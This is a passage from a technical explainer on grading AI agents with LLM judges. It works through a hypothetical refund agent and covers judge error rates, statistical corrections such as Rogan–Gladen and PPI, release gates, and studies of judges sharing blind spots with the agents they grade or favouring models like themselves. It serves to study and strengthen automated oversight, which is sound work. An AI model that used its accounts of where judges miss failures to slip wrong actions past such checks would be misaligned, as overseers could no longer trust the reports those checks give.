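| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Two equally accurate judges can also tend toward opposite errors. On one set of phone runs, Wang and colleagues found that judges built on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were both 88.8% accurate, but GPT-5.2 passed 75.6% of the successful runs and Qwen passed 93.6%. The reported precision figures imply a specificity of about 97% for GPT-5.2 and 86% for Qwen, so J is about 0.73 and 0.79 respectively. Qwen would track changes in the success rate better, but a shop worried about wrong payments might still choose GPT-5.2 because it passes far fewer failures.

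Public rankings of judges are a poor substitute for measuring these rates on one's own runs. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers.

### How a judge shrinks a fall

A judge's raw score, p, is the share of runs it passes. These include successful runs that it passes correctly and failed runs that it passes by mistake. If θ is the true success rate, the expected raw score is:

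```
p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

old version, θ = 80%:  0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 78%
new version, θ = 70%:  0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 72%
```

The true success rate fell by 10 points, but the judge's score fell by only 6. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θJ + (1 − q0), so the score changes by J times the change in the true rate, and J is 0.6 here. Schultzberg explains that this rescaling holds only if the judge is equally accurate on both versions.

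The shrinkage makes regressions harder to detect. The sample size formula used earlier for regression gates gives about 290 independent trials per version to detect this fall with a perfect grader, and about 810 with this judge. A gate that allows a 5-point fall in the judge's score allows an actual fall of more than 8 points.

This judge's score for a single version is right on average only when the true rate is 75%. The score tends to be too low for agents above that rate and too high for agents below it.

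### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

```
θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

old version:  (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 80%
new version:  (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 70%
```

The shop doesn't know q1 and q0, so it has people grade a calibration set of runs that the judge has also graded. If the judge passes 90 of 100 runs that people call successful, the estimate of q1 is 90%. Chance affects this estimate too, so the corrected score has three sources of uncertainty: the runs that only the judge graded, the human-labeled successes and the human-labeled failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine them as follows, where n is the number of runs with only a judge's verdict,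 and m1 and m0 are the numbers of labeled successes and failures:

```
variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0
                        + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²
```

With 1,000 judged runs and 100 labels of each kind, the old version's 95% interval is 80% plus or minus 9.4 points. Judging a million more runs would reduce the margin only to 8.4 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. Dividing by J² also widens the interval when the judge is weak. At J = 0.3, the same uncertainty in the raw score and the judge's error rates would make it twice as wide.

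Ignoring the judge's errors gives a narrower but misleading interval. With 10,000 runs, the uncorrected interval would be about 77.2% to 78.8%, which excludes the true 80%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate except at a few values, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### How many human labels the correction needs

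Lee and colleagues give an example using the same judge as above (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7), in which about 200 labels, half successes and half failures, are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. But the example assumes a raw score of 30%, which corrects to a success rate of zero. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the formula gives an interval 17 points wide with 200 labels, and getting below 10 points takes about 560 labels.

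Dividing the labels unevenly helps. If q1 and q0 are high, the best ratio of failures to successes is approximately:

```
m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]
```

The team needs more labeled successes when the raw score is high, and more labeled failures when the judge often passes failures. It can start with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to estimate the error rates. For the old version of the refund agent, the ratio is about one labeled failure to two labeled successes, which reduces the total from 560 labels to about 475. The shop could instead label a random sample of 475 runs, with about 380 successes and 95 failures, and get an interval nearly as narrow.

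The shop could ignore the judge and report the success rate from those 475 human labels alone. The interval for that estimate would be only about 7 points wide, so using the judge makes the estimate worse here. At an 80% success rate, a judge's sensitivity and specificity must both reach about 89% before the corrected score beats using the same labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes between chatbot answers, and none was good enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

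Correcting a weak judge this way can still save money if the shop reuses the labels. It might label 475 runs in March and then apply the same q1 and q0 every week until summer. Choosing carefully which runs to label may save more. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used 32.5% fewer labels this way in *Metric Match*. Very small calibration sets rarely help. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 48 labels per version were too few for a precise corrected figure.

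### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative, prediction-powered inference (PPI), corrects the judge's pass rate without q1 and q0. The team takes a random sample of runs, has people grade them, and measures how far the judge's pass rate on those runs is from theirs. If people pass 160 of 200 runs and the judge passes 156, the judge's pass rate is 2 percentage points too low. The team then adds 2 points to the judge's pass rate on the other runs.

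A refinement called PPI++ starts with the human pass rate and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in choosing the sample:

```
θ = human pass rate in the sample
    + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other runs
           − judge's pass rate in the sample)
```

If the sample contained unusually easy refunds, the judge would pass a larger share of them than of the other runs, and the formula would lower the estimate. The formula ignores the judge when the weight λ is 0 and is ordinary PPI when λ is 1. The best value depends on how informative the judge is, and for the refund judge it is about 0.56 when the number of judged runs is very large.

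Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labeled runs are a random sample of the same traffic. Their formulas give these margins for the refund agent with 200 labels and a very large number of judged runs:

| Method | 95% margin around 80% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.8 points |
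| Human labels only | ±5.5 points |
| PPI | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 points |

PPI++ benefits somewhat even from this mediocre judge, so it is the better default when the shop can label a random sample of the runs it wants to measure.

### When the calibration set no longer matches

The ranking can change if the agent's success rate has moved since people labeled the runs. Suppose the shop calibrated its judge when 80% of runs succeeded, and a holiday sale then brings harder requests that cut the true rate to 50%. The judge's raw score is now 60%. PPI adds the old 2-point correction and gives 62%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 50%, the true rate.

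Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen because it stays valid when the success rate changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a rival method based on continuous scores, confirmed this in its tests. When the success rate changed, the bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.7 points on average, while the rival's estimates were off by up to 14 points. Without a change, however, the rival was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen.

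Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, questions whether a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying one set of error rates to two models can make the better one appear worse, with high apparent confidence. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the same can happen with two agents if the judge's errors depend on what the agent did during the run.

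Lee et al. and Fiedler disagree mostly about which assumption is realistic. When the same version of the refund agent faces a new mix of requests, reusing q1 and q0 is more defensible than reusing PPI's 2-point adjustment, though it could still fail if the new requests are harder for the judge to grade. For a new version of the agent, Fiedler's results are a good reason to label some of its runs and check whether J has changed. An interval for the change that includes zero doesn't by itself prove that the old calibration is safe.

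### Using an imperfect judge in a release gate

A release gate requires a decision as well as an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for deciding whether an agent's failure rate is below a set limit. The test converts the limit into the failure rate that the judge would report, then lowers that rate to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

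Suppose the shop wants to release a version only if fewer than 20% of its runs fail. At exactly 20%, the refund judge would fail 70% of the bad runs and 10% of the good ones, or 22% of all runs. With 10,000 judged runs, 100 labeled failures and 100 labeled successes, the limit becomes:

```
0.22 − 1.645 × √( 0.22 × 0.78 / 10,000
                  + 0.2² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100
                  + 0.8² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 )  =  17.7%
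```

The new version passes if the judge marks fewer than 17.7% of its runs as failures. The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of releasing a version at or above the 20% limit to about 5%.

That protection makes the gate strict: a version would need a true failure rate of about 13% to have an even chance of passing. If the shop knew the judge's error rates exactly, a version with a 19% failure rate would have the same chance. With 200 randomly chosen human labels and no judge, the rate would be about 15%, so this judge again does worse than people alone. With a judge that has 95% sensitivity and specificity, it would be nearly 17%. Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for when a judge is worth using, which a team can check before paying for thousands of verdicts.

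In Feng and colleagues' experiments, tests based on PPI usually approved more of the good models than their own test did. They accept that loss because their test shows which of the judge's errors is causing the problem. Its guarantee is approximate and becomes unreliable with very few labels or very rare failures. The shop must choose its judge on separate data, just as it must when tuning a judge's instructions. The test suits a fixed minimum, such as the 80% task success that Maiorano's gate required, but not a comparison with the old version.

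*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* presents a method for getting more from a small calibration set. The method estimates the agent's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that best fit all the human labels and judge verdicts. It keeps the error rates within limits calculated from the labeled runs. For example, if the judge passed 45 of 50 successes, the default limits would keep its sensitivity between roughly 83% and 93%. The limits prevent the method from choosing implausible error rates just because they fit the unlabeled runs slightly better.

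On data about toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Applying it separately to runs grouped by the judge's confidence increased the reduction to as much as 30%. The reductions were largest when there were the fewest labels. The method introduces some bias if the limits exclude the judge's real error rates. When failures are rare, a wrong limit on how often the judge fails good runs distorts the estimate most, because nearly all the runs are good.

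## When the judge shares the agent's blind spots

A judge's error rates can change even when nobody changes the judge. A new version of the agent may make a kind of mistake that earlier versions didn't, and the judge may not recognise it.

Suppose the shop's refund policy says, near the end, that if an order arrives in several parcels, the 30 days start when the first one arrives. A customer received the first parcel 34 days ago and the last one 20 days ago. The agent counts from the last parcel and issues a refund. A judge that misreads the policy in the same way will pass the run. The agent and the judge share a blind spot, a kind of error that the agent makes and the judge fails to recognise. This judge would also fail an agent that correctly refused the refund.

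Running more trials or sampling more live traffic won't expose the error, because the judge will keep passing it. The error is found only when a person or a code check applies the right rule to one of these runs.

### Two versions with the same score

Suppose version A of the refund agent succeeds in 80% of runs. The judge passes 95% of its successes (q1 = 0.95) and fails 80% of its failures (q0 = 0.80). Version B has new instructions and gets the parcel rule wrong, so it succeeds in only 70% of runs. The judge grades B's other runs as accurately as before, but it passes the parcel failures as readily as it passes successes. In 1,000 runs of each version, this happens:

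| | A: runs | A: passed | B: runs | B: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 800 | 760 | 700 | 665 |
| Failures of the old kinds | 200 | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| Parcel failures | 0 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 |

Both versions score 80%, so a regression gate that relies on the judge would see no fall. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help if the shop reuses the error rates it measured on version A:

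```
B with A's error rates:      (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 80%
B with its own error rates:  (0.80 + 0.55 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.55 − 1) = 70%
```

The second line uses a q0 of 0.55 because the judge fails only 165 of B's 300 failed runs. People have to grade some of B's runs to discover this. A random sample of 100 would contain about 30 failures, and the judge would pass 13 or 14 of them instead of the six expected from A's error rates.

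*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* gives formulas that show why the old calibration fails. B is 10 points worse than A, but their scores are equal, so the comparison is wrong by 10 points. Ordinary shrinkage accounts for 2.5 of them, because a judge with a J of 0.75 would show a 10-point fall as 7.5 points. The other 7.5 come from the blind spot, because the judge passes 45% of B's failures, compared with 20% of A's, and 30% of B's runs are failures. Using A's error rates removes the 2.5 points of shrinkage but divides the remaining 7.5 by 0.75, so the error is still 10 points. Two versions of similar quality have little shrinkage to remove, so in a close comparison the old calibration can easily add more error than it removes.

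### How often models make the same mistakes

The example depends on the judge and the agent making the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models do this. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. Their data covered 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

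On HELM, the models agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. The Hugging Face questions mostly had ten options, and the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models tended to deviate from human ratings in the same direction.

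Their regressions show which pairs of models agree most when both are wrong:

| Type of pair | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | not measured | +7.6 points |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

A judge from a different company therefore seems to give only modest protection, and two strong models may share more of their errors than two weak ones. Some of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys, though. When a key is wrong, two models that both choose the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake. This would affect accurate models most because they make few real mistakes.

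Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as a judge, and counted other models' answers as correct if they matched the judge's own. Every judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted the mistakes they shared. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong. If the shop upgrades its agent but keeps an old judge, real improvements could look like regressions. This is a crude model of a judge, though, because a real one also reads the agent's reasoning, which can correct or mislead it.

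Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that did read the answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward accuracy, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), works as follows for questions with the same number of options:

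```
observed = for each question, multiply the two models' probabilities
           for each option and add the products; then average over
           all questions
chance   = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2) / (options − 1)
CAPA     = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)
```

Here a1 and a2 are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. If both are 80% and each question has four options, chance agreement is 65.3%, and an observed agreement of 75% would give a CAPA of 0.28. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would, and a higher value means they make more of the same mistakes. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

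Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key, much as a production judge has to. The average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was 0.84.

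Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve better scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5 72B gave its small relative Qwen2.5 7B a score of 71% and Llama 3.1 70B a score of 67%, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). Similar models may also write in a similar style, so the study doesn't prove that shared mistakes caused the higher scores. It does suggest that a team can't avoid the problem just by choosing a judge that isn't the agent's own model.

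### Whether judges favour their own outputs

Self-preference is a separate problem, in which a judge grades its own output more favourably than equally good output from another model. A judge that misreads the parcel rule will pass the wrong refund whichever model issued it. Replacing the judge with one from another company should remove self-preference, but it will remove the blind spot only if the new judge reads the rule correctly.

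Researchers disagree about how common self-preference is, because a judge may prefer its own answers when they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate bias from justified preference by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of their quality. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue that such comparisons still mislead. When a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better one, it is grading a question that it answered badly, and it may be unsure which answer is right. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge still preferred the wrong answer to the better one.

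Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference in 37,448 comparisons exceeded the control, which was the judge's preference for other models' wrong answers. For example, on a general knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65%, compared with about 42% for other models' wrong answers, so at most 23 percentage points were due to self-preference. The control removed the effect entirely for some models but not for others. The larger Qwen models kept a clear bias on several tests.

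Another explanation is that judges prefer text that is familiar to them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were about equally predictable to each judge. Even among the most predictable outputs, self-preference remained on a coding benchmark, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no bias), but almost disappeared on a health benchmark, at 1.03.

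The results for agents are mixed. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports that judges gave customer service agents from their own model family an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a Claude judge passed Claude's failed runs on websites 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge passed Llama's failures 7.9 percentage points less often than those of other agents. Only three of the 14 same-family comparisons showed a difference clearly distinct from zero.

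*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini judged a set of runs, but Claude ranked first when experts labeled the same runs. The two agents' success rates differed by only 1.7 points under the experts' labels, so a small error of any kind could have reversed their order, even if GPT-4o-mini did not favor a model from its own family.

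Roytburg and colleagues found that judges show much less favouritism than alleged, but that they often accept other models' wrong answers to questions they answered badly themselves. This makes the result less reassuring for a regression gate than it first appears, because the shop would lose the same money on wrong refunds whether its judge was biased or mistaken.

### Judges that helped to train the agent

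A judge can also be related to an agent through training data. Companies often train a small, cheap model on text from a larger one. If the larger model then grades the smaller one, it may reward features that the smaller model copied from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this bias "preference leakage" in their paper of the same name. They describe three ways the judge can be related to the source of the training data: the two are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family.

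The main experiment tested the first of these. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The large models then judged the students against each other. Suppose GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score is the average of this excess for the two judges, each measured on its own student.

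| Judges compared | Mistral 7B as student | Qwen 2.5 14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues call the problem widespread, but in this table it is large only in the pairs that include Gemini. In further tests, the bias was greater when a larger share of the students' training data came from the judge, and when the students were smaller. The researchers suggest that small models mainly learn repeated surface features, such as format.

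This matters to the shop if it trains its own refund model on conversations written by the model it uses as a judge. The refund model could learn the judge's style, which would earn it undeserved points for clarity and empathy. It could also learn the judge's misreading of the parcel rule, although the experiment didn't test whether models inherit such mistakes. The team may not be able to check whether a model it buys was trained on the judge's output, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

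### When borrowed calibration favours the wrong model

Fiedler's biology test, in which Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, shows how badly a comparison can go wrong. The first model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly, and the second, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 71.8% correctly. Gemma was therefore 4.8 points better, but the judge's verdicts gave these estimates:

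| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with each model's own error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with each model's own labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores ranked the wrong model higher, and the borrowed calibration made the error much larger because it divided the difference by Qwen's J of 0.38. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the right model higher but exaggerated its lead.

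The main cause was the judge's lower sensitivity for Gemma, not a shared blind spot. It passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It was poor at catching wrong answers from both models, with a specificity of 35% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen. Some of its rejections of correct answers may have been reasonable, because a model can choose the right option after a poor argument. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the official label depended only on the final answer.

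Using a judge from another company wouldn't have solved the problem. Gemma 4 31B, from the same family as Gemma 3, also rated Gemma 3 below Qwen, by 11.5 points before correction and 21.8 after. This is the opposite of the effect expected from self-preference. Averaging the two judges' scores would have preserved the error they share.

The same test on maths questions shows that a small difference in J can also make a comparison misleading. Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, and the difference in Mistral Large's J between the two was small enough to be due to chance. Even so, borrowed calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded zero.

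### Tests on newer judges and coding agents

Most of this evidence comes from exam-style questions and older models. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* is a better test for teams that release agents because it applies recent judges to agents' work. The judges graded 35 coding agents' solutions to 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agents combined a simple scaffold with different models and settings. The judges saw the bug report and the agent's code changes but couldn't run the code. The benchmark's own tests served as the reference.

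The study used 20 pairs of old and new versions, chosen before any verdicts were seen. The table's last two columns give the average error in the estimated difference between the versions.

| Judge | Failed solutions passed, median agent | Range across agents | Error with raw scores | Error with old version's calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
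| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

The old version's calibration made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5, a factor of about five. We would expect some increase with such weak judges, but in simulations with judges whose error rates didn't depend on the agent, the error rose by a factor of only about 1.5 to 1.7.

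The judges were also more likely to accept failed solutions from stronger agents. On the same problems, they accepted a share of the better half's failed solutions that was 21 to 26 percentage points higher than for the worse half. A follow-up with eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands, found the same pattern, although it used the same 250 problems.

A new version is usually meant to be stronger than the old one, so this pattern tends to make upgrades look better than they are. On average, the judges overstated the improvement by 2.8 points. In eight of the 60 comparisons, they showed a significant improvement that the tests couldn't confirm, and in three they missed one that the tests had detected. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was upgraded to a high-effort setup, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, while GPT-5 mini reported +8.0 and GPT-6 Sol +9.6. No judge confidently reversed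 the direction of a change that the tests had established.

It is harder to tell how many of these errors were shared blind spots. If judges can't recognise mistakes on problems that similar models can't solve, they should pass more bad solutions to the hardest problems. The share of failed solutions that the judges passed was indeed 38 to 48 percentage points higher on problems that no other agent solved than on problems that every other agent solved. But the study found the reverse in the web runs that Lù and colleagues collected, where judges passed about 12% of failures on tasks that no other agent had completed and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had completed.

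Some of the judges' apparent errors may also be due to the benchmark, which is known to have faulty tests. A separate GPT-5.5 grader, which could see the human fix, reviewed a sample of solutions that failed the tests but that most judges had passed. It disagreed with the tests on 23% of them. The grader may share the judges' mistakes, so its disagreements don't prove that the tests were wrong, but adjusting for them barely changed the link between an agent's strength and the judges' errors.

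Some evidence also supports reusing calibration. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* tested this on the web runs by leaving one agent out of the calibration data each time. In all eight tests, calibration improved the estimates of the probability that a run had succeeded. This doesn't contradict the results for coding agents, because if a judge is too generous to every agent, calibration can improve its estimates for single runs and still misstate the gap between two similar agents.

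### Customer service agents and missing evidence

Bodhwani and colleagues tested judges on agents closer to the shop's, using 25 configurations of 14 models on τ²-bench and checking the results mainly against the final state of the database. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the whole group well, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for pairs further apart. The error rate on close pairs was 30% for GPT-5.4, 39% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for a pooled score. A team comparing two versions of the same agent will usually have a close pair.

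People can have the same blind spot if they see only what the agent wrote. Three people rated 150 of the conversations for satisfaction without knowing whether the task had succeeded. Of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, nearly the same as the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3%). Two language models closely reproduced the human ratings, so a team that checked its judge against those ratings would have found excellent agreement without learning whether customers got their refunds. The labels in a calibration set need to come from people who can see the outcome.

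### Errors with other causes

A judge can favour the wrong agent even if it doesn't share that agent's mistakes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on older runs from τ-bench's online shop, where they succeeded 71% and 62% of the time, respectively. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead.

GPT-6 Sol was applying a rule that the benchmark's scoring ignored. Under the shop's policy, the agent should not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, about seven times in each successful one, while GPT-4o never did it in most of its successful conversations. The judge cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. If the rule matters to the company, GPT-6 Sol found a real fault that the database check couldn't detect. If it doesn't,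 the judge's instructions should say so. Either way, a calibration of the judge on Claude's conversations wouldn't carry over to GPT-4o's, because the two agents break the rule at different rates.

The software around the judge can also fail. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. The agent's release gate reported no failures in 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them, such as orders that the agent placed without clear confirmation or lost after confirmation.

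Despite this apparently severe blind spot, the judge had recorded many such problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, 114 of its written notes described a fault in the confirmation step or the cart. The scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so the judge filed 113 of those notes under brand voice. The gate didn't use the judge's scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. A team that finds a missed failure should therefore read the judge's explanation before blaming the judge model, because replacing the model won't help if the explanation already mentions the fault.

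### When checking is easier than doing

Checking an agent's work can be much easier than doing it, which is the strongest reason to expect a judge to catch the agent's mistakes even when both use the same model. The refund agent has to understand the customer, choose tools, remember what it has already done and write a reply, perhaps over 30 messages. The judge may need to answer only one narrow question about the finished run. It may also have information that the agent lacked, such as the final database rows.

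A judge that uses the same model as the agent is also more likely to catch an occasional slip than a mistake the model makes every time. Suppose the model misapplies the parcel rule at random in 30% of attempts. If the judge's errors are independent of the agent's, it should catch about 70% of the bad refunds. If the model misapplies the rule every time, the judge will catch none. Repeated offline trials with a database check can help the shop distinguish the two cases, because a task that the agent fails in all five trials is more likely to involve a shared blind spot than one it fails once.

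A judge's accuracy can depend on how much of the run it is shown. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted known faults into correct runs from a simulated support desk. A small judge given only the customer's request and the final reply failed to detect four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the original, correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every one of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. However, a script had inserted the faults, so they weren't mistakes that the judge's own model tends to make. The result shows that a judge can fail because of what it is shown, but it doesn't show that more information will correct a misreading the judge shares with the agent.

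Bodhwani and colleagues found a smaller difference in a more realistic setting. When a judge read the task and the tool calls as well as the conversation, 20% of the runs it passed had failed. The figure was 33% for a judge that saw only the conversation and rated the customer's satisfaction. Among all runs, 40% failed. The two judges also had different instructions, so the extra information may not explain the whole gap.

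Checking can be hard even for a strong model. The judges that graded code without running it had a median J of only 0.19 to 0.38 on the version pairs, because a wrong fix can look as plausible as a right one. A refund is usually easier to check, since the judge only has to compare a few dates and amounts with the policy. But if the agent and the judge both overlook the line about parcels, the judge is unlikely to catch the mistake.

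## Giving the judge evidence the agent did not supply

A judge that misreads the parcel rule will keep approving wrong refunds until it is given contradicting evidence from a source other than the agent or itself. That source can be the order record, a written answer, a model that reads the rule correctly, or a person.

### Checking the outcome in code

When the right result depends on recorded facts, code can replace the judge. For the parcel rule, a few lines of code can find the earliest delivery date in an order, add 30 days and compare the result with the refund date. The code has to work out whether the refund was due, because a new row in the refunds table shows only that the agent issued it.

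*OpenComputer* (2026), a test of agents that operate desktop software, compared a coded check and an LLM judge with human graders on 120 runs. The coded check, which read the exact state of each application, matched the human verdict on 113 runs. The LLM judge, which first searched the trace for the steps most likely to contain evidence, matched it on 95. The judge missed errors that are hard to see on a screen, such as an agent typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. When agents worked in a terminal, the judge saw only part of the output and had to infer the rest.

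Coded checks fail when the person who writes them shares the agent's misunderstanding, or when the database lacks a fact they need. For example, if the orders table keeps only the last delivery date, the code will count from the last parcel, just as the agent did. A developer who asks the agent's own model to write the check may reintroduce the same misunderstanding.

Building a test database also takes work. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) avoids this work by having a language model infer the database's final state from the trace. But the inferred state is only another model's interpretation of the same text. If a refund went through after a timeout, the trace doesn't show it, so the inferred state may be wrong.

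A coded check and a judge can also agree on most answers mainly because both reject most of them. *AgentLTL* (2026) used both on 1,917 traces to decide whether agents' answers were grounded in the evidence. They agreed on 77.6% of the traces, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09, because the check accepted just 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%. The paper concludes that the judge treated passing the check as necessary but not sufficient. The figures don't support that, since they imply that both accepted only about 2.5% of answers, so the check must have rejected more than half of the answers the judge accepted. A team that finds high agreement but low kappa needs a person to read some of the disputed runs.

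### Giving the judge a correct answer

When code can't check an agent's answer, a person can write a correct one for the judge to compare it with. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer. Five of the models then served as judges.

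The table covers only questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly. It gives the judge's agreement with the human graders as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
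| Phi 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges were close to guessing on these questions. Having the judge solve the problem first, as is often advised, barely helped because its solution was wrong. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the human reference helped much less, raising kappa from 0.46 to 0.59. Newer judges would answer more of these questions correctly, but they would presumably still need a reference for the ones they got wrong.

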